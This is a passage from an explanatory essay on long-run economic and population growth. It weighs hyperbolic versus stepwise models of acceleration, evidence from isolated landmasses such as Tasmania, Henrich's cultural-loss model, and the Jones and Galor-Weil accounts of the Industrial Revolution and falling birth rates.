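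Under some simplifying assumptions, and with research effort measured by spending, his estimate of B implies that β, the parameter for how hard ideas are to find, is about 0.8. Roodman gets 4.0 from American data since 1930 using the same measure of effort. A β of 0.8 would help explain how growth could accelerate for so long, but the estimate relies on the same uncertain series and assumes that the acceleration was a single process.

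### Three kinds of economy

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes De Long's series with several exponential curves. In its simplest version, world output is the sum of separate economies, such as hunting, farming and industry, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing economy that starts very small has no visible effect on the total for a long time. Once it becomes the largest part of the total, the growth rate of world output jumps to that economy's rate.

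This version needs an extra curve, with no obvious meaning, between farming and industry because the Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a simple sum of curves allows. Hanson prefers a second version in which an old and a new economy can help each other, as when better farming frees workers for factories. This makes the modeled transition more gradual, so three curves are enough.

| Kind of growth | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred version |
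|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Between farming and industry | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Hanson's preferred version has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve. But it ought to fit better, because it has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has two or three. The world economy also has not yet reached the 6.3-year doubling time that the model estimates for industry. In the model, growth approaches that rate gradually and industry becomes dominant around 2020, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

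Hanson replaced the oldest population figures in his series with newer ones, including an estimate of half a million people between one million and 500,000 BC. Roodman traced that estimate to a calculation that appears to contain an arithmetic mistake. Multiplying the stated area by the stated density of settlement gives 9.65 million people, more than twice the usual figure for 10,000 BC. Hanson's doubling time for hunters is therefore much less certain than its three significant digits suggest.

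If history is a series of jumps, growth could still become much faster. In Hanson's preferred version, each new kind of growth was more than a hundred times as fast as the last. Another jump of similar size would make output double about every two weeks, and he thinks this could happen within a century. His forecast extrapolates from two or three jumps, which is very little evidence.

### Garfinkel's case against a long acceleration

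Everyone agrees that growth accelerated during the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, asks whether it was already accelerating before then. A series with almost no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterward would also give a B above zero, so a positive B estimated from data that include the modern period cannot show that the acceleration began earlier.

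He first objects that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come, as far as he can tell, from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Taking the figures at face value, he fitted the population growth rate to a power of population up to 1700 and got a confidence interval for the exponent of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, which would mean a constant growth rate, so the premodern data do not establish acceleration even if they are accurate. Kremer's weighted regressions did find acceleration before industrialization, but they use data starting a million years ago, when growth was close to zero. Much of the evidence for acceleration in those regressions may come from the difference in growth between foragers and farmers, which could reflect a single jump.

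Garfinkel then looked for evidence that does not depend on the atlas. Archaeologists can estimate past populations by counting radiocarbon-dated charcoal, bones and other remains, assuming that more people leave more remains. The resulting curves often show an isolated burst of growth, which the archaeologists typically attribute to the start of intensive farming in the region. Population estimates also exist for China, where records are better than in most places. Garfinkel judges the best-founded series to be at least weakly in tension with the hyperbolic theory.

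He leans toward what he calls a phase transition, in which some barrier fell or some new feedback began around the Industrial Revolution. He notes that most prominent economic historians describe it that way. Farming societies had to get nearly all their energy from plants, by eating them, burning them or feeding them to animals, and industrial societies do not. He finds it hard to believe that one equation with fixed parameters describes both. But he does not claim to have shown that growth before 1700 was constant, and he mainly concludes that nobody knows much about growth in that period.

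### Noise, free parameters and the value of B

Roodman replied that Garfinkel often tests the wrong hypothesis. Evidence against B = 1 counts against Kremer's particular version, but growth accelerates toward infinity at any B above zero. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. His interval for B excludes 1, but it includes zero and reaches almost to Roodman's estimate of 0.55, which has its own margin of error. The premodern data are therefore consistent with both constant growth and something close to Roodman's model.

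These data are so weak that changing a single figure can reverse the trend. In Kremer's series, average population growth rose from 0.037% a year in the 10,000 years before AD 1 to 0.061% between then and 1500. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, growth fell from 0.042% to 0.034%. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defends continuous acceleration, concedes that the error could easily be larger than this. The data therefore provide very little evidence about whether growth accelerated between the first farmers and 1500.

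Christiano thinks that without those data, we should prefer the simpler theory. A model with three exponentials has more parameters to adjust, and he thinks people take it seriously mainly because they already see farming and industry as revolutions. He also points out that three exponentials fit growth badly since 1500, the period with the best data. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few hundred years need not look like a sum of exponentials. He adds that crops from the Americas raised population at that time, which was partly a historical accident.

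They also disagree about what counts as noise. Christiano tried fitting random growth models to the radiocarbon curves and found that single runs of a continuous process look much like them, including the bursts. Anyone who chooses the breakpoint after seeing the data can make two separate curves fit well. He thinks that only the Chinese series is good enough to count as evidence by itself, and that it is compatible with continuous acceleration after some smoothing.

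This is a good reason not to treat every steep section of a graph as a revolution, but random shocks can also make a continuous model fit almost any data. Roodman argues that models can be compared fairly only if each specifies how its shocks behave. By that standard his own model fails in the nineteenth century. He is open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes, but he has not found a simple theory of why they happen.

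Whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few jumps matters less for forecasts than the long debate suggests. Holden Karnofsky relied on Roodman's curve in a series of essays about AI. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he concludes that his case would be somewhat weaker without the curve but still intact, because a history of jumps also allows for another and the theoretical argument for explosive growth does not depend on ancient data. Garfinkel himself says that a forecast based only on the two past jumps should put the odds of a third above even.

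### Evidence from remains and genes

Some newer population series seem to show smooth acceleration, but the smoothness of one of them, HYDE, is not independent support for Roodman's model. HYDE is a historical database that climate researchers use. *The lost millennium*, an essay on premodern growth, lists its growth rates, which rise from 0.024% a year in the tenth millennium BC to 0.049% in the third and 0.075% in the first, with one small dip. HYDE takes its early figures from McEvedy and Jones and similar sources and interpolates between them, and Roodman finds no sign that it adds new information.

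Radiocarbon dates provide evidence independent of the atlas, but they don't fit neatly with either steady acceleration or a few jumps. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly) found that population grew about 0.04% a year over most of the last 12,000 years, and that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers of the same period. This is evidence against both a steady acceleration and a jump at the start of farming. However, the method has a weakness at the transition to farming, the period that matters most to the dispute, because people who settle down and start using different tools and buildings may leave more remains without becoming more numerous. Garfinkel put the chance that radiocarbon data are useless for this question at about one in three.

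Genetic estimates are even less useful. Geneticists use the diversity of people's DNA to infer an "effective population size", which is not the actual number of people. As one reader of Garfinkel's essay explained, if a farming people wipes out its neighbors and fills their land, the total population may rise while genetic diversity, and with it the effective size, collapses. Ancient DNA shows that such replacements were common.

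### Whether the curve points to population

Roodman's equation has only one variable, output, so even a perfect fit would not show that people caused the growth. An example in Roodman's plain-language account illustrates this. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output. In each generation, every input grows by the amount of output. In the first generation, all inputs double. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the second, each input rises from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold, to 36.

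If the number of workers stays constant, and labor, capital and skills matter equally, output rises from 1 to 3.2 and then to 15.5, growing by a factor of 3.2 and then 4.9. Growth is slower but still accelerates, so a GWP series from this economy would also give a B above zero.

If ideas are hard enough to find, this economy cannot keep accelerating with a constant workforce. Roodman's condition for explosive growth puts that limit at β = 3, with research effort measured by spending. His long-run estimate of β is 0.8, well below the limit, but his estimate for the United States is 4.0. If the US estimate describes the present, investment in machines and skills is not enough to keep growth accelerating. The workforce would also have to grow with output, as it did when more food meant more people, or computer programs would have to do workers' jobs.

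Even if growth sped up in a few jumps, population could still be a cause. Hanson suggests that a new kind of growth may be possible only in an economy above some minimum size, or that people in a larger economy make more attempts to find one. More people would then bring the next jump sooner, even if the growth rate stayed constant until then.

Garfinkel's more direct objection is that China had about thirty times as many people as Britain during the Industrial Revolution but contributed almost none of the key inventions. A defender of the theory can answer that it applies to the whole population that shares ideas and does not predict where in that population an invention will appear. Roodman adds that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that more people in more societies will try out more of both. These answers meet the objection, but they make the theory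 harder to test with world totals and do not explain why Britain industrialized first.

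## Peoples separated by the rising seas after the Ice Age

World totals cover only one history, in which population, technology and much else rose together. A better test would compare the technology of groups of different sizes that had been kept apart for thousands of years. A natural experiment close to this began about 10,000 BC, when melting ice sheets raised the sea over the land that had joined Asia to Alaska and Australia to Tasmania. The Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, then had almost no contact with one another until European ships arrived.

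### Land, people and technology in 1500

If people were spread equally thinly everywhere when the seas rose, a larger landmass had more people and therefore more potential inventors. The feedback loop between population and technology that Kremer proposed would then have widened its lead. Dividing his population equation by land area gives the density of people after t years:

d(t) = d₀ / (1 − c d₀ T t)

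Here d₀ is the density at which every region starts, T is the region's land area, and c is the constant that links population to its growth rate. A larger T makes the denominator smaller and the density higher. If technology advanced at a rate unrelated to population, land area would not affect density.

The table gives Kremer's figures for 1500. He calculated the last column from the equation, choosing c so that the equation fits the Old World.

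| Region | Land area (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² | People per km² by the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians did too, but without the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with population, the four regions still inhabited would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling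 in this order, and all five, including Flinders Island, would have a 1 in 120 chance.

These odds overstate the evidence, because they come from four or five cases and are valid only if nothing else about a large landmass helps technology. Flinders Island adds little evidence, since a drought or an epidemic could have wiped out such a small population whatever tools it had.

Population density fits the model less well than technology does. Tasmania may have had more people per square kilometer than the mainland, which Kremer attributes to the desert that covers more than half of Australia. The equation correctly predicts that density would barely rise on the two smallest inhabited landmasses and would rise greatly on the largest, but its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimated density.

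It also needs a value of c more than six times as high as the one Kremer estimated from world population. With the lower value, the Old World's population would have grown by only 18% in 11,500 years. Kremer suspects that the starting estimate of about 4 million people worldwide is too low. If the population was 10 million, and if sub-Saharan Africa counts as a separate region, the predicted density for the Americas rises to about 0.2 people per square kilometer. The landmasses therefore fit the theory's predicted ranking much better than its numerical predictions.

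### What else comes with a large landmass

A larger landmass also has more wild plants and animals worth farming, as Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). Of the 14 species of large mammal that people domesticated before modern times, 13 came from Eurasia and its North African fringe, one from South America and none from Australia. This difference could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors had no effect, and four cases are too few to separate the two explanations. Ashraf and Galor's finding that farming began earlier where there were more domesticable species supports Diamond's argument.

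Diamond also pointed out that Eurasia runs east to west, so crops could spread far within a climate that suited them, while in the Americas they had to cross the tropics. Mexicans put wheels on clay figurines and Andean peoples used llamas to carry loads, but no one combined the two to make a cart pulled by llamas. This second argument is about how many people shared ideas, so it is compatible with the population theory. But it makes the Americas harder for Kremer to explain, because his equation already predicts too few people there when it treats the two continents as one pool of inventors.

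Climate complicates the use of population density as a measure of technology. Dow and Reed (2008), in *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, argue from archaeological evidence that before farming, population rose and fell mainly with the climate and that new techniques had at most a small effect. They note that rainfall, frost, the slope of the land and the variety of habitats predict density among more recent hunter-gatherers. The comparison between Australia and Tasmania is therefore more informative about tools than about population density.

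Earlier settlement cannot explain the ranking. By Dow and Reed's dates, people were in Australia by 36,000 years ago and reached the Americas only about 15,000 years ago, so Australians had far longer to develop their technology. But even when sea levels were low, reaching Australia took a voyage of at least 55 miles across open sea. Australia was therefore already isolated from Asia before the ice melted, which makes Kremer's assumption that all regions started equal in 10,000 BC doubtful. He concedes that Australia may have begun with a lower population density for this reason.

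Errors in the population estimates matter less here than in the world series. Kremer notes that McEvedy and Jones's figures for the Americas and Australia are at the low end of a wide range. But even if the Americas had four times as many people as McEvedy and Jones estimate, their population density would still be less than a third of the Old World's.

Domesticable species and the orientation of continents also cannot explain why Tasmania was behind mainland Australia, since neither place had farming. The two peoples had common ancestors and lived 200 km apart. Tasmania is therefore the most useful case, and it raises the possibility that a small population can lose technology as well as invent it slowly.

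### How a small population could lose a skill

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut the island off from the mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' whole toolkit had about 24 items, according to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004). Mainland Australians had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, barbed spears, sewn bark canoes and possum-skin cloaks.

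Some of the difference seems to be due to loss. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years. Fish bones vanish from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago. Early European visitors described Tasmanians who were astonished at the Europeans' catches and refused to eat them. (One archaeologist suspects that the older fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished.)

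Henrich explains such losses by the way people learn. Suppose N people differ in their skill at making nets. Each learner tries to copy the best net maker. Most fall short, but a few do better than their teacher through luck or experiment. The next generation tries to copy the new best net maker, and the process repeats.

Two numbers describe the copying. Let a be the typical amount by which a learner falls short of the teacher, and let b be how widely the results vary. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. An average learner then falls short by a − 0.577b, while the best of N people is ahead of the average by b ln N. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the lead of the best person minus the loss in copying:

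change in average skill = b ln N − (a − 0.577b).

Average skill rises only if N is larger than

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577).

A skill that is hard to copy has a high a relative to b and needs many more people to sustain it. For example, if a is 8 and b is 1, the threshold is about 1,670 people. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by 0.87 per generation, and with 1,000 it falls by 0.52. If a is only 5, the threshold is 83 people, so the same drop in numbers slows improvement without reversing it. A shrinking population could therefore lose its nets while still improving its simple stone tools, which is what Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania. He estimates that only 800 to 1,000 of the island's roughly 4,000 people could have taught a given skill, because men and women did different work and children were not yet skilled.

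Henrich's model is about how populations keep techniques, whereas the growth models are about how they invent them. In the idea production function, a small population makes slow progress but does not lose ideas once they are found. In Henrich's model, every generation has to learn a technique again from people who know it, which matters most where knowledge exists only in people's memories and practical skills.

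The two theories also differ in how much extra people help. In Kremer's simplest model, a thousand times as many people make technology grow a thousand times as fast. In Henrich's, each doubling of the population adds the same fixed amount to the change in skill. In the example with a = 8, going from 4,000 learners to 4 million makes skill improve only about nine times as fast. Even fully confirming Henrich's model would not show that population affects growth as strongly as Kremer assumed.

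### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, to answer the objection that a cold, wet island might have had less use for complicated tools. Tierra del Fuego is colder still, and its people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish, but they had bows, harpoons, fishing nets and sewn capes, and they made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps using seven different tools. There were at least twice as many of them as there were Tasmanians, and they were in contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two tropical islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland and tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples.

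Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its application to Tasmania. They say that bone points are the only kind of artifact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians made more difficult things, such as woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes. If the hardest skills disappear first, as Henrich predicts, bone points should have outlasted the baskets, shelters and canoes.

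Their other main objection is that learners in small societies don't search for the best practitioner. Most field studies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. In computer simulations where people copy only their parents, or copy whatever most others do, there is no link between population size and skill.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that people typically learn from their parents first and then from someone better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn from great hunters. Henrich's original article had also covered this mixture. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and otherwise copy their parents, skill changes more slowly, by the factor p, but the critical population stays the same. This result assumes that no skill is lost on average when children copy their parents, because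 the equation gives no change in skill when p is zero. If children also fell short of their parents on average, the critical population would depend on p.

In this reply, Henrich and his coauthors left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that the theory depends little on one example. There is a strong case for a large difference between Tasmania and the mainland, but a much weaker one that Tasmanians once had most of the missing tools. Henrich himself describes them as tools that people had lost or never developed.

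### Counting tools on other islands and continents

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same pattern in ten island societies in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They counted the kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools each society had at the time of early European contact, and the parts in each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which has one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever, which has 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people but between five and six times as many kinds of tools, which is closer to Henrich's weak effect of population size than to Kremer's proportional one.

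Contact with other islands may explain some of the exceptions. Yap had frequent contact and 43 kinds of tools with fewer than 5,000 people, while Manus had little contact and 28 kinds with 13,000 people. But the Trobriand Islands had frequent contact and only 19 kinds of tools, and ten societies are too few to settle how much contact adds to the number of tools.

Larger samples give different answers for farmers and hunter-gatherers. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Mark Collard and colleagues studied 40 small farming and herding societies. Population size explained 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of tool parts, while the risk of food shortages explained no significant additional variation. Collard's group had earlier found no relationship between population size and tools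 among 34 hunter-gatherer societies. *Tool use as adaptation*, an overview of research on tool use, reports that the same researchers found evidence that riskier environments led to more elaborate tools among North American hunter-gatherers at the time of early European contact.

Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Kline and Boyd's study and one by Collard's group on 45 food-producing societies supported population size as an explanation. The other six did not, and four of those found that only environmental risk mattered. Neither of the two supportive studies accounted for specialization, which may explain their results instead. Larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time blacksmith can master harder techniques than someone who must also farm and fish.

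Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies used the census population of each group, while the theory is about everyone who shares information. Foraging bands visit, trade and marry across group boundaries, so a band of 500 may draw on the skills of many thousands. This would explain why headcount predicts the tools of isolated islanders better than those of foragers on a continent. But the theory is unfalsifiable unless someone measures contact between groups, because any small group with good tools could have had unrecorded neighbors. Henrich and colleagues criticize the negative studies for not trying to measure this contact, but a fair test of their own explanation also requires measuring it.

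### Experiments with students

In a laboratory, researchers can set the size of a group and control who sees whose work. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) recruited 366 male college students to play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then chose which to make in each round and could learn from others in their group. The larger groups forgot less of what they had seen, improved the designs more often and were more likely to retain both skills. This is close to a direct test of Henrich's mechanism, and Derex's team concluded that the mechanism works.

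In *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014), Andersson and Read reanalyzed the same data and concluded the opposite, that the larger groups performed worse. A later experiment also went against the theory. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Nicolas Fay and colleagues had successive generations of participants make paper planes after seeing planes from one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distance improved over the generations only among those who saw one person's work, and they did no better than people working alone. Those who saw more planes had better ones to copy but apparently couldn't keep track of them all.

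Henrich's model assumes that learners can find the best teacher without any time or effort, but this seems to have been difficult even with four paper planes. A large population contains better examples, but people benefit from them only if they can tell which ones are better and have time to study them.

### Contact against headcount

The most extensive historical test separates a state's own population from the population of the world. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, used Seshat, a database of past societies, to follow 46 military technologies in 373 states and smaller political units, across 35 areas of the world and almost 10,000 years. They measured each area's distance from the Silk Routes, the trade network across Eurasia, as a rough indicator of its access to other people's ideas. World population and nearness to the network both strongly predicted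 military technology, as did the arrival of ironworking and cavalry. The state's own population played no major role.

This is what the theory predicts if techniques spread across borders. But the result for world population is weaker evidence than it looks. World population at any date is the same for all 35 areas, so another quantity that rose over time could take its place, as in Kremer's regressions. It also includes people whose ideas could not have reached a given area. For example, people in Mexico in AD 1000 had no access to Chinese crossbows. The result for nearness to the Silk Routes is more convincing because nearness differs from place to place, although it may also reflect the threat of mounted raiders from the steppe.

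Britain shows how contact can make up for small numbers. Kremer notes that it fell behind the continent after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC. Immigrants then brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC, so Britain did not need a population large enough to invent either. Japan, which Kremer thinks had a similar history, is a poor example because its foragers were making some of the oldest pottery in the world.

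*Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) distinguishes three ways that numbers and contact can help: more people invent more tools, a tool that many people know is less likely to disappear, and groups that meet can combine their tools into new ones. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) argues that it also matters who learns from whom, so the number of people who share information is not quite the right measure. If 10,000 people all learn from the same three masters, they may preserve little more variety than a village would.

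Kremer's equation gives a rough estimate of how much contact could increase population. Suppose an ocean had split the Old World and its population into two equal halves in 10,000 BC. With the value of c that Kremer fitted to the landmasses, the two halves together would have had about 5 million people in 1500, instead of 407 million. The real loss would surely have been smaller, because the equation exaggerates small differences as the predicted population approaches infinity. But any model where ideas are nonrival would predict some loss, since each half would have to discover for itself what the other already knew.

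## The Industrial Revolution and the fall in birth rates

World population grew by two thirds between 1750 and 1850, from 720 million to 1.2 billion. In Kremer's simplest model, technology should therefore have been improving about two thirds faster in 1850 than in 1750. The change in England was much sharper. Gregory Clark, in *The Industrial Revolution*, finds that efficiency growth rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, seemingly within 50 years of 1800. A gradual rise in population cannot explain such a sudden break in one country unless something made the economy respond abruptly to it. It is also puzzling that birth rates later fell in the countries where technology was improving fastest.

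### How much of the rise Jones assigns to population

Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (published in 2001), simulated the world economy in steps of 25 years, starting in 25,000 BC with 3.34 million people. Ideas follow the usual equation, with λ = 3/4 and β = 1/2:

growth of A = θ R^(3/4) A^(−1/2)

R is the number of workers multiplied by π, the share of output that goes to inventors. People switch between making goods and looking for ideas until both pay the same, so π is also the share of workers who look for ideas. π reflects patents, prizes and royal patronage, as well as ordinary property rights, without which a patent is worth little.

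Births and deaths both depend on income. People divide their time between earning a living and raising children, and their choice makes births per person rise and fall with the ratio

(c − 50)^0.81 / w

where c is yearly consumption in 1990 dollars and w is what a person would earn by working all the time. Everyone dies if consumption falls to $50. Slightly above that level, a raise greatly increases what is left after subsistence, so people have more children. At higher incomes the 50 hardly matters, and because the exponent is below 1, the top of the fraction grows more slowly than the bottom. Time with children now costs more in lost wages, and births fall. With these numbers, births peak at an income of only about $270.

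Deaths keep falling as income rises:

deaths per person = 1 / (18.2 z^(−0.08) + 0.8 z), where z = c/50 − 1.

About 5.1% of people die each year at $250, and 1.1% at $5,000. Population growth, which is births minus deaths, rises from roughly zero at $250 to 1.8% at around $4,500, then drops to 0.8% at $20,000 and zero at $50,000. The figure for $50,000 is a guess that Jones made before fitting the curve.

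With π fixed at 0.5%, the simulation produces thousands of years of very slow growth and then a sharp rise around the time of the Industrial Revolution, but it overestimates the population throughout. Jones then let π vary and calculated the value in each period that makes the model match Kremer's population figures exactly. In periods when population grew more slowly than the model predicts even without inventors, he set π to zero and lowered productivity, as a war or famine would. The table compares the resulting number of new ideas per year with the number between 25,000 and 10,000 BC. Multiplying the figures for the three causes gives the last column, apart from rounding.

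| Period | More people | More past ideas | Larger share for inventors | New ideas per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC to AD 1 | × 1.4 | × 1.1 | × 27 | × 39 |
| AD 1 to 1000 | × 19 | × 2.0 | × 6.9 | × 267 |
| 1000 to 1500 | × 27 | × 2.3 | × 17 | × 1,027 |
| 1500 to 1900 | × 38 | × 2.6 | × 39 | × 3,834 |
| 1900 to 2000 | × 108 | × 4.2 | × 245 | × 110,467 |

World population was almost 500 times as large in 1900 as in 25,000 BC, but duplication of research reduces its contribution to a factor of 108. Up to 1900, population and rewards for inventors contributed about equally. In the twentieth century rewards contributed more, as π rose from 0.4% to 5%. If π had stayed at its nineteenth-century value, the simulated economy would still have had an industrial revolution, but more than 300 years later. Jones concludes that, at least with these parameter values, an industrial revolution was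 inevitable at some point, but it did not have to happen when it did.

The factor of 245 is much less certain than it looks, because Jones did not measure π. He set it to account for whatever the other two causes leave unexplained in the population figures, so the effects of printing, the scientific method or a lucky crop would all count as better rewards for inventors. He also assumed the twentieth-century value of 5%. Some of the implied values are strange, such as a slightly higher share for 1000 to 500 BC than for the nineteenth century, when patents and factories were spreading. Jones notes that the centuries before Christ brought writing, metals and better ships, but leaves open whether inventors earned more then.

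The causes also multiply one another's effects, so there is no unique way to divide the credit among them. The same improvement in property rights has an enormous effect with 1.6 billion people but had little effect in 25,000 BC, when humanity in the model took several hundred years to have one new idea.

Not every version of the model produces an industrial revolution. Income per person rises in the long run only if ideas accumulate fast enough to outweigh the crowding of the land, the same condition that made population growth accelerate in the Malthusian economy. With λ = 1, a land share of one third and the modern American β of 3, income per person never takes off.

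### Fewer children with more schooling

*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1999) presents a model in which a smooth increase in population can cause an abrupt break. The model is an early example of unified growth theory, the attempt to explain stagnation, industrialization and modern growth with a single set of equations. As in Kremer's model, a larger population speeds up technical change. Schooling does too, and it depends in turn on how fast technology is changing.

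The last link comes from the economist Theodore Schultz. If farming methods have been the same for generations, children learn all they need by watching their parents, and school adds little. When methods change every few years, parents' knowledge goes out of date, and the ability to judge new methods becomes valuable. India's green revolution gives Schultz's argument some support, because new crop varieties raised the return to schooling and enrollment rose in response.

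Parents in the model care about both the number of their children and what the children will earn. Once income is comfortably above subsistence, they spend a fixed share of their time on children, so

number of children = time for children / (basic care per child + schooling per child).

A parent who spends 30% of adult life on children will have three if each child takes 10%, but only two if schooling takes another 5% per child. Parents choose no schooling until technology changes faster than a threshold rate. Above that rate, they choose more schooling the faster technology changes.

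While population is small, technology improves too slowly to reach the threshold. Population and the speed of progress rise slowly, but schooling stays at zero. At an intermediate population, the economy has two stable outcomes, one with no schooling and slow progress and the other with much schooling and fast progress. An economy that starts in the slow outcome stays there. At a still larger population, the slow outcome disappears, and schooling and technical change increase each other until the economy settles at the fast outcome.

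Population growth first rises and then falls during this change. When poor parents become richer, they can spend more time raising children, and at first this outweighs the incentive to invest in schooling. Galor and Weil call this phase post-Malthusian, and Europe went through something similar. Total output in Western Europe grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and 0.6% between 1700 and 1820, and population growth accounted for about two thirds of the increase in both periods. Population growth was 40% as large as output growth from 1820 to 1870 and 20% as large from 1929 to 1990. Average schooling among English people rose from 2.3 years for those born in 1801–05 to 9.1 for those born in 1897–1906. Annual births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

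The model's order of events is right, but according to the figures, Britain built its first factories with a workforce that had barely been to school. Galor and Weil accept that some of the new machinery reduced the need for skill in the long run, but argue that adjusting to any new technology takes skill at first. Their model shows that gradual population growth could have set off a sudden change. It does not show that the population of 1800 was near the tipping point, because it contains no estimated numbers.

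The two models also differ on why births fell. Parents in Jones's model have fewer children because wages are high, while those in Galor and Weil's model respond to fast technical change and would not have fewer children just because they were richer. In Galor and Weil's model, a constant, educated population also sustains constant growth forever, the strong scale effect that Jones had argued against in 1995.

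### Why China did not industrialize first

China's population rose from 130 million in 1650 to 420 million in 1850, yet it had no industrial revolution. Mokyr and Voth (2009), in *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700–1870*, call this a puzzle for any theory in which population size is critical. Britain also fits such a theory poorly, because it industrialized even though its population had hardly grown in the half century before 1750. Before Britain rose, Europe's most successful economies tended to be city states. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts had already pointed out that bigger countries did not grow faster.

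China's record does fit the Malthusian half of the theory. If income per person stayed the same and land's share of income was one third, technology had to improve by about 48% to feed 3.2 times as many people, or 0.2% a year for two centuries. The true figure may be lower, because crops from the Americas and newly farmed land also fed people, and living standards may have fallen. So China probably made some technological progress, which supported a larger population instead of raising incomes. This leaves unexplained why no acceleration like England's followed.

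Justin Yifu Lin's answer, which Mokyr and Voth find interesting, is that the source of inventions changed. When people discovered better techniques by accident while working, a country with more farmers and smiths made more discoveries. This would explain why China did so well under the Song dynasty (960–1279). Once progress came from theory and deliberate experiment, the number of farmers mattered much less than the number of experimenters. In the idea equation, R changes from the whole population to a small part of it, whose size depends on schools, incentives and custom.

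The economic historian Joel Mokyr has long studied those incentives and customs. *A Culture of Growth* (Mokyr, 2016) argues that Europe and China had similar levels of technology and intellectual activity, but that Europe was divided into many states. A thinker who offended one ruler could find refuge with another and still reach readers across the continent. In China, the ruling elite kept control of the country's own version of the Enlightenment. Mokyr also stresses that inventions keep coming only if people understand why the earlier ones work. He shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this finding (Nobel Prize, *Joel Mokyr*, 2025). In his Nobel lecture, Mokyr (2025) put incentives for the most able potential inventors and scientists first among the conditions for new useful knowledge.

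Good institutions in this sense are not the same as free markets. In *The origins of the Great Divergence*, Branko Milanovic reviews the work of the historian Peer Vries, who describes Qing China as having an integrated market, a small government and low taxes. By those standards, China was closer to Adam Smith's ideal than Britain was, but it did not have an industrial revolution.

Robert Allen offers an explanation based on relative prices rather than culture or population. As *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?* recounts, labor in England's coal districts was more expensive relative to energy than anywhere else in the world. The first practical steam engine, Thomas Newcomen's, wasted so much fuel that it was profitable only where coal was very cheap. On this view, someone in another country might have had the same idea and sensibly dropped it. Galor and Weil suggest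 that Europe also benefited because grain from the Americas and emigration there relieved the pressure on land before birth rates fell.

These theories explain where the Industrial Revolution began better than they explain when. Europe had been politically divided for many centuries before 1700, and England's coal deposits were far older, so neither can explain by itself why the Industrial Revolution began in the eighteenth century rather than much earlier. A growing stock of people and ideas is a natural candidate for explaining the timing.

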